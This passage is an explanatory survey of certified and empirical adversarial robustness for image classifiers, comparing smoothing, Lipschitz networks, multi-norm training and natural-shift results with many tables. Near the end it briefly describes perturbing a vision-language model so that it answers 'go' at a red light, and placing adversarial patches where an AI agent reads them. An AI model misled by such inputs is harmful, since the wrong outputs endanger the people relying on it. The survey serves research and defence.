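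A trainer who wants several noise levels needs a network for each. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and others introduced in 2020, avoids this by placing a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The two together count as the base classifier, so the theorem still applies. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to recover images from noise of many strengths, each with its own timestep $t$ and a scale factor $\alpha_t$. To classify one noisy copy, they find the timestep where

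$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1 - \alpha_t}{\alpha_t} ,$$

multiply the noisy copy by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image, and pass the estimate to the classifier.

A diffusion model normally removes noise over hundreds of steps. Carlini and colleagues found that this gives sharper images than removing the noise in one step, but lower accuracy, because the model adds details that can belong to another class. A single step gives a blurry image that is mostly faithful to the original. A later kind of sampler that adds no fresh noise did better than a single step, but it ran the model 35 times for each noisy copy.

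Training the denoiser on many noise levels also improves accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images with noise at $\sigma = 0.5$, a classifier was right 60.1% of the time when the images were first cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3% of the time when the denoiser was trained on the full range of levels.

Smoothing itself predates Cohen and colleagues. Lecuyer and others had proposed it under the name PixelDP, with a looser guarantee. The table gives certified accuracy at L2 radii, as Carlini and colleagues compiled it:

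| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, 2019 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | – |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61.0% | 43.0% | 49.0% | 37.0% |
| Denoised smoothing, 2020 | 56.0% | 41.0% | 33.0% | 14.0% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 79.3% | 65.5% | 71.1% | 54.3% |

Part of the last gain comes from classifiers trained on larger datasets. A classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned on denoised images reached 76.7% and 63.8% on CIFAR-10, which preserves most of the gain there. These figures are several years old. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added a second, local round of smoothing after the diffusion model and reported 53.0% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, compared with 36.0% for the best earlier method in its comparison.

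The attacks that broke diffusion purification do not affect these results, because a certificate depends only on the votes.

### Choosing the noise level

Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results, with 10,000 votes per image, show what $\sigma$ controls:

| σ | Clean | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
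| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling, which is about $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 votes. Stronger noise raises the ceiling but hides more of the image, which lowers accuracy at every radius that weaker noise can also certify. A tester should therefore choose the smallest $\sigma$ whose ceiling is well above the radius they want to certify.

Published tables usually use the best $\sigma$ for each radius, so one row can combine results from several classifiers. For example, the 71.1% and 54.3% in the previous table come from classifiers with clean accuracies of 82.8% and 77.1%, respectively.

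### What an L2 radius leaves uncovered

Gaussian noise gives a guarantee only in the L2 norm. The radius of 1.16 in the example does not cover a change that moves every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which has an L2 length of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255$, or about 1.74. It covers L-infinity changes only up to about 5/255. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a radius of 1.74 requires one class to win about 99.975% of the votes, and few images come close to that. Carlini and colleagues' best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0 was 36.4%.

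Methods built for the L-infinity norm also certify much lower accuracy than networks achieve under attack. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, reached 41.78% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 54.75% clean accuracy. They trained on the same generated images as Wang and others, whose adversarially trained network scored 70.69% under AutoAttack. The two figures bound the robust accuracy of different networks, so the gap reflects both the difficulty of proving robustness and the constraints that provable methods place on a network.

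Other researchers have extended smoothing to changes in a limited number of pixels and to rotations and shifts, as *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) describes. Smoothing for the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, usually uses Laplace or uniform noise.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that certifies predictions nearly ten times faster by calculating how noise spreads through a locally linear approximation of the network. With uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the paper reports 81.0% accuracy at an L1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for an earlier method that counts votes. Such a large gain calls for caution, because a calculation on a linearised network gives a guarantee for the real one only if it bounds the approximation error.

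### Networks with bounded sensitivity

A network can also provide certificates without any voting if its designer limits how fast its scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves the output by more than $Kd$. For a network with class scores $F_i$ and an L2 Lipschitz constant of $K$, the prediction $y$ cannot change within the radius

$$\frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x)}{K\sqrt{2}} .$$

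If $K$ is 1 and the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the radius is about 0.49. Computing it takes a single pass through the network, and the result is deterministic. Smoothing works on a related principle. Brau and colleagues show that $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's vote share has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$, which leads to Cohen and colleagues' radius.

Every standard network without attention layers has a Lipschitz constant, but multiplying the constants of its layers usually gives an estimate far too high to certify a useful radius. Designers therefore give each layer a constant of 1, typically with orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of the vectors they multiply. They can penalise departures from orthogonality during training, compute the weights from free parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, or restrict the optimiser to orthogonal matrices.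 Training must also push the class scores apart, or the certified radii will be correct but close to zero.

Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a score margin of 10.2, but the margin vanished within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

Generated images help these networks as well. Hu and colleagues report the following certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, at L2 radii of 36/255 (0.14), 72/255 (0.28) and 108/255 (0.42):

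| Weights | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

For the smaller network, generated images added 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points at the three radii. The gains at the two larger radii exceed the maximum of 8 points that Brau and colleagues cite from earlier work. They also cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. The gains may level off sooner with generated images, since Altstidl and colleagues found little difference between using five million and ten million.

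The mix of real and generated images matters too. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) reports that training on generated images alone lowered certified accuracy, whereas in Wu and colleagues' adversarial training, generated images alone did almost as well as the best mixture. The paper's explanation is that generated images are easier to classify on average, so adding some lets training focus on a robust boundary instead of on hard cases.

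Smoothing still certifies more at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 without outside data, it reached 63.8% at a radius of 0.5 in 2022, more than the 55.8% in the table at the smaller radius of 0.42. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, Hu and colleagues' two-billion-weight network reached 22.4%, while Carlini and colleagues reached 54.3% using smoothing and a classifier trained on additional data. Hu and colleagues' design reached 41.2% at 36/255, but that radius is very small for ImageNet. Spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 values, it allows a change of less than a tenth of one 8-bit step per value.

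A bounded network takes far less computation to certify. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processed 825 images per second, so the 100,000 votes for each test image took about two minutes. Certifying all 10,000 test images at one noise level would take one graphics processor two weeks. A bounded network needs one pass per image, or 10,000 for the whole test set.

The certificates are proofs about exact numbers, but software computes with rounded ones. Brau and colleagues describe a case in which a certifier rated 98.42% of MNIST test images robust at an L2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. A common source of error is the power method, which estimates a layer's Lipschitz constant from below. If it stops early, the estimate is too low and the certified radius too large. Running a strong attack inside the certified radius is still worthwhile,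 because one success would reveal a bug in the certifier.

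## Whether the gains hold under conditions not trained for

A certificate covers one norm and radius, and a robust accuracy figure covers one norm and budget. Real attackers and cameras change images in other ways, so a trainer also has to test a hardened classifier on changes it was not trained on.

### Larger budgets

Adversarial training at 8/255 penalises only errors within that budget, so the nearest error may lie just outside it. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) gives an example with L2 attacks on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on attacks with a budget of 0.5 had 60.82% accuracy at that budget. The paper's own method, which uses no adversarial examples and shapes the network's gradients to look meaningful to people, reached 55.39%. At a budget of 1.0, however, the paper's method did much better. Because rankings can change with the budget in this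 way, Biggio and Roli recommend plotting the whole curve of accuracy against budget.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) tested Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network against L-infinity attacks with increasing budgets. The network's accuracy fell to chance at 128/255, where every classifier must fail. Its accuracy fell less abruptly than that of an undefended network, but above 40/255 small networks trained with weight decay were more accurate. In one test in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020), a network trained on L2 attacks was only marginally better than an undefended one at distortions of 20/255 or more.

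### Other norms

On CIFAR-10, a typical limit on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is 12. This lets an attacker change 12 of an image's 3,072 values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged. An L-infinity attack at 8/255 can change the values by a total of about 96, eight times as much, but it never changes any value by more than 8/255. Training on it therefore never includes large changes to a few values.

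Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18, against different attacks. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under the attacks in all three norms.

| Trained against | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
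| L∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| One norm per batch, at random | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| Worst of the three norms | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| L1 or L∞ in each batch | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

L-infinity training gives considerable protection against L2 attacks and almost none against L1 attacks. Improving L-infinity robustness does not close the gap. A WideResNet that Gowal and others trained with extra photographs reached 65.6% accuracy under L-infinity attacks, 17.5 points above the network in the first row. It was about seven points better under L2 attacks and less than two points better under L1 attacks, and the L1 gain is within the sampling error of the 1,000 test images. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 hardened at an L-infinity budget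 of 4/255 had 29.8% accuracy at that budget, 17.7% at an L2 budget of 2, and 0.0% at an L1 budget of 255.

### Training against several norms at once

The "worst of the three norms" method runs a separate attack in each norm and trains on whichever example has the highest loss. It gave the best combined accuracy in the table, but lost 2.4 points under L-infinity attacks and 3.6 points on clean images. It also took about three times as long as L-infinity training, at 466 seconds per epoch compared with 151.

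Croce and Hein save most of that time by attacking each batch in only one norm and leaving out L2 attacks altogether. A linear classifier shows why this can work. If the correct class has a score of $s$, an L-infinity attack fails when $\varepsilon_\infty \|w\|_1 < s$. The best L1 attack spends its whole budget on the input with the largest weight, so it fails when $\varepsilon_1 \max_i |w_i| < s$. Since $\|w\|_2^2$ is never larger than $\|w\|_1 \max_i |w_i|$, the L2 distance to the nearest error satisfies

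$$\frac{s}{\|w\|_2} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{s}{\|w\|_1} \cdot \frac{s}{\max_i |w_i|}} \;>\; \sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty \, \varepsilon_1} = \sqrt{0.0314 \times 12} \approx 0.61 .$$

A linear classifier that resists both attacks resists every L2 change within the standard budget of 0.5, but for an arbitrary classifier the guarantee covers an L2 distance of only about 0.22. Networks behaved more like the linear case. When Croce and Hein varied the two budgets while keeping their product the same, the curves of accuracy against L2 budget stayed similar. The network resisted L2 attacks almost as well as one trained on them, and training took 160 seconds per epoch.

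A little extra training can make an already hardened network more accurate across several attacks. Three epochs raised the large WideResNet's accuracy under all three attacks from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its L-infinity accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, one epoch raised a vision transformer's combined accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%. The same short training worked much worse on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

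The result depends on the chosen budgets. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of the weights, reports higher combined accuracy than earlier methods at two sets of budgets. One set allows L2 changes of up to 1.5, alongside the usual 8/255 for L∞ and 12 for L1. The linear argument does not cover L2 changes that large, since it guarantees robustness only up to about 0.6.

### Attacks outside any norm budget

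Croce and Hein also tested WideResNets against eight attacks that none of the networks had trained on. Some change only a few pixels, a patch or a frame around the image. Others search for the most harmful fog, snow, patterned (Gabor) noise, warping or change to the JPEG encoding. The perceptual network in the table comes from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) and trained on changes limited by a measure of visual similarity. Its design differs from the others, so comparing it with them is rougher.

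| Test | Ordinary | L∞ | L2 | Perceptual | L1 or L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.4% | 81.9% | 87.8% | 82.6% | 79.1% |
| Few pixels | 0.1% | 7.3% | 13.2% | 23.3% | 39.5% |
| Patch | 8.1% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| Frame | 2.6% | 26.2% | 17.7% | 21.7% | 30.5% |
| Worst-case fog | 47.3% | 36.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% | 34.8% |
| Worst-case snow | 3.9% | 35.9% | 22.1% | 25.6% | 33.4% |
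| Patterned noise | 35.0% | 52.5% | 43.5% | 41.8% | 50.2% |
| Warping | 0.2% | 59.4% | 56.6% | 53.5% | 58.6% |
| JPEG encoding | 0.0% | 5.1% | 14.0% | 13.7% | 38.7% |
| All eight attacks | 0.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 8.0% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C average | 71.6% | 72.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 71.3% |

Every kind of adversarial training transfers to some unseen attacks, but unevenly. L-infinity training raised accuracy under warping from 0.2% to 59.4% but lowered it under fog. Training on both L1 and L-infinity attacks gave the best combined result, though the network classified fewer than one image in six correctly under all eight attacks.

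*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) found on ImageNet that L-infinity training carried over poorly to other attacks, and that adding L2 attacks to the training helped little. Training on L1 attacks seems to supply the missing protection. A network trained on L1 attacks alone reached 40.9% against changes to a few pixels, compared with 7.3% after L-infinity training.

Adding more attacks to the training can also make a network less robust to some attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measures how three epochs of training on one of 21 attacks change a network's accuracy under the others. Training on norm-limited attacks helped against most attacks that imitate natural changes, such as weather, but training on most of those natural-looking attacks reduced robustness to norm-limited ones.

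Rotations and shifts far exceed the usual budgets, although people hardly notice them. If a sharp black-and-white edge 32 pixels long moves by one pixel, 96 colour values change by the full range. The L2 length of this change is about 9.8, nearly 20 times the standard budget. Engstrom and others showed in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2019) that rotations and shifts alone can fool leading models. Random cropping trains a network on random small shifts, not on the worst shift for each image.

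In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who combines spatial and L-infinity changes. They proved that in a simple statistical setting no linear classifier does better than a trivial one against this attacker, though the proof does not rule out a robust neural network. In their experiments, a version of TRADES adapted to the combined attack did best.

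### Fog, contrast and other corruptions

Like noise training, adversarial training raises average corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10-C but fails on fog and contrast. Ford and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network on 15 corruptions, leaving out Gaussian noise. It averaged 80.9% accuracy, against 76.3% for the ordinary network.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
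|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% |
| Elastic stretching | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% |
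| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |

The hardened network did better on eight corruptions and worse on seven. It did better on average, but only because of its gains on the three kinds of noise and glass blur. Its loss on brightness, about seven points, is close to its loss on clean images, so brightness changes seem to do little harm. Fog and contrast changes do more. At the mildest contrast setting the hardened network was eight points behind the ordinary one, and at the strongest it was 30 points behind (55.3% against 85.7%). On the strongest fog it reached 44.2%, against 76.6% for the ordinary network.

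The perturbation budget may partly explain why adversarially trained networks do worse on low-contrast images. A network trained at 8/255 learns to ignore differences of a few steps between pixel values. If two neighbouring areas of a photograph differ by 80 steps, cutting the contrast to a tenth reduces the difference to eight, which is within the range the network has learned to ignore. An ordinary network can still use that difference.

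The average benefit of adversarial training also depends on the norm. In the previous table, the L-infinity network gained only one point on CIFAR-10-C over the ordinary network, the L2 network gained 7.6, and the network trained on L1 and L-infinity attacks gained nothing. All the hardened networks lose far less accuracy than the ordinary one from clean to corrupted images, but their clean accuracy is lower.

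### Newly collected photographs

Corruptions are still artificial changes to existing images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to corruptions carries over to unaltered photographs. They ran 204 ImageNet models in 213 test settings, including ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the original process, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in many kinds of scene.

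A model that is more accurate on the old test set usually does better on new photographs too. To separate this effect from real robustness, they fitted a curve $\beta$ through 78 ordinary models, which gives the accuracy on the new set to expect from a model's accuracy on the old one. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above that curve, and the relative robustness of a hardened version $f'$ is its gain over the original model:

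$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big) , \qquad \tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) .$$

Suppose hardening lowers a model's accuracy from 76% to 65% on the old set and from 64% to 58% on the new one. If ordinary models with 65% on the old set typically reach 52% on the new one, the hardened model's effective robustness is +6 points (58 − 52) and its relative robustness is −6 (58 − 64). It loses less accuracy on the new set than ordinary models that match it on the old one, but a user who wants correct answers on the new photographs would do better with the original model. Taori and colleagues therefore look for methods that raise both effective and relative robustness.

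Ordinary models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly followed the curve predicted from their ImageNet accuracy, and most hardening methods left a model on that curve or close to it. Robustness to artificial changes predicted little about robustness to natural ones. The main exception was training on more varied data, and its benefit was small. Effective robustness, the accuracy above the curve, was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 classes and 1.5 points for several trained on a billion Instagram images. Size alone was not enough, since a network trained on 300 million images from Google's collection scored −0.23.

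Adversarially trained models did stand out on video, in a test where a model has to classify all of about 20 neighbouring frames correctly, even though the frames look nearly identical to people. The models' average effective robustness was 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on another. But their relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, because they had lost so much accuracy on ordinary images.

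Hendrycks and others replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) with four new datasets covering changes such as artistic style, blur and geographic location. They found that larger models and artificial augmentation can help with natural changes after all, mainly those in texture and fine image detail. These methods did not help when photographs came from other places, and no method helped consistently. The disagreement is partly about which natural changes to count, since real blur and unusual textures resemble the artificial alterations more than a new collection of ordinary photographs does.

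### Training sets of billions of images

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 pretrained models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It tested them on six groups of image changes that require no access to the model: random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, inserted objects, ImageNet-C corruptions and artistic renditions. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after a change, so lower is better.

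On average, the success rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model weights. Larger models also tend to have larger training sets, so the researchers fitted both effects together:

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46 \log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53 \log_{10}(\text{weights}) .$$

Almost all the benefit then comes from model size, and using ten times as many images lowers the success rate by less than half a point.

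The quality of the images seems to matter more. Attacks succeeded least often against DINOv2-G, a model with 1.14 billion weights trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Their success rate was 10.3%, compared with the roughly 20% that the formula predicts. Models trained on about 155 times as many images nearly matched it. The models also differ in design and training method, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of image quality.

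Zimmerli and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on images with geometric masks. The training carried over to masks with new shapes, sizes and angles, but not to masks in new colours, which resembles the narrow transfer between kinds of noise that Geirhos and colleagues found. Six people tested on the strongest version of one mask stayed above 93% accuracy, while even the best models reached only about 87%.

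The low success rates do not imply resistance to gradient attacks, which the study leaves for future work. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes one attack that suggests vulnerability. The target was PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. Its image encoder belongs to the SigLIP family, which was trained on billions of images and did well in the comparison of pretrained models. Given a picture of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go, the model answered "stop". After small changes to the picture, made with full access to the model, it answered "go".

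### Attacks on deployed systems

A vision-language model chooses each next word by classifying over its whole vocabulary, so gradient attacks carry over to it with few changes. The consequences can be wider, because an attacker can aim for any word, including words the application's designers never planned for. NVIDIA recommends checking the model's inputs and outputs and keeping separate safety controls, since the effect of a wrong answer depends on the surrounding system.

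The same post points out that attackers rarely control every pixel, but they may be able to put a sticker on an object or place an advertisement on a web page that an AI agent reads. Such a patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, but it is brittle in the physical world because its effect depends on position, lighting, shadows and camera noise.

Visual patterns can cause perception errors without exploiting a network's weights. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes tests on stereo cameras, which judge distance by matching each point in one camera's view with the same point in the other's. On a striped surface, one stripe can match several others, and each match implies a different distance. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, a vehicle's perception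 system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger automatic braking. Fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker.

Every system the team tested had this weakness, including both conventional algorithms and AI models. The team addressed it by modifying the systems rather than adding training examples. They changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and changed the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. The announcement includes no error rates, and the team is due to present the study in November 2026. Robustness to perturbations of up to 8/255 would not obviously help here, because the pattern is plainly visible and the fault lies in the matching.

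Gilmer and others argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most defence papers studied abstract games not tied to any particular security problem. They asked researchers to state what a plausible attacker wants and can do. Such an attacker often has no reason to stay close to a given image. For example, someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, blur it or choose another picture.

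Adversarial training can help an attacker who submits unaltered photographs and needs only one to be misclassified. Suppose a filter misclassifies 5% of such photographs, and the attacker has ten suitable ones whose errors are independent. At least one will get through about 40% of the time. If adversarial training raises the error rate to 13%, close to that of Mądry and colleagues' network, the chance rises to about 75%. Ford and colleagues similarly argue that errors on randomly corrupted images already show that a model is insecure, since an attacker can use those images too.

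The attackers in NIST's phishing example fit this description, since most of them used simple edits. The traffic-light and stereo-camera attacks were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often criminals use them.

### What each method changes

| Method | Improves | Leaves largely unchanged | Worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise training | Accuracy on noise, pixelation and glass blur | Accuracy under strong L∞ attacks | Accuracy on fog and contrast; clean accuracy |
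| Mixed image operations, such as AugMix | Corruption accuracy, most on corruptions that resemble the training | Accuracy on most newly collected photographs | Little; gains often shrink on unfamiliar corruptions |
| L∞ adversarial training | Accuracy under L∞ and L2 attacks, in noise and under warping; stability between video frames | Accuracy under L1 attacks and on most newly collected photographs | Accuracy on fog and contrast; clean accuracy |
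| Training on several norms | Accuracy under L1 and L2 attacks, patches and changes to a few pixels | Average corruption accuracy, compared with an ordinary network | L∞ accuracy, by about 2 to 11 points; clean accuracy |
| Extra or generated images in adversarial training | Accuracy in the norm trained on; clean accuracy | Accuracy under L1 attacks, in tests with extra real images | Training time, when the number of images grows |
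| Randomized smoothing | Provable L2 robustness | Provable L∞ robustness at 8/255, which stays low | Clean accuracy as the noise grows; prediction time |
| Larger models and more varied data, without attacks | Accuracy on some natural changes, masks and colour changes | Vulnerability to gradient attacks | Computing cost |
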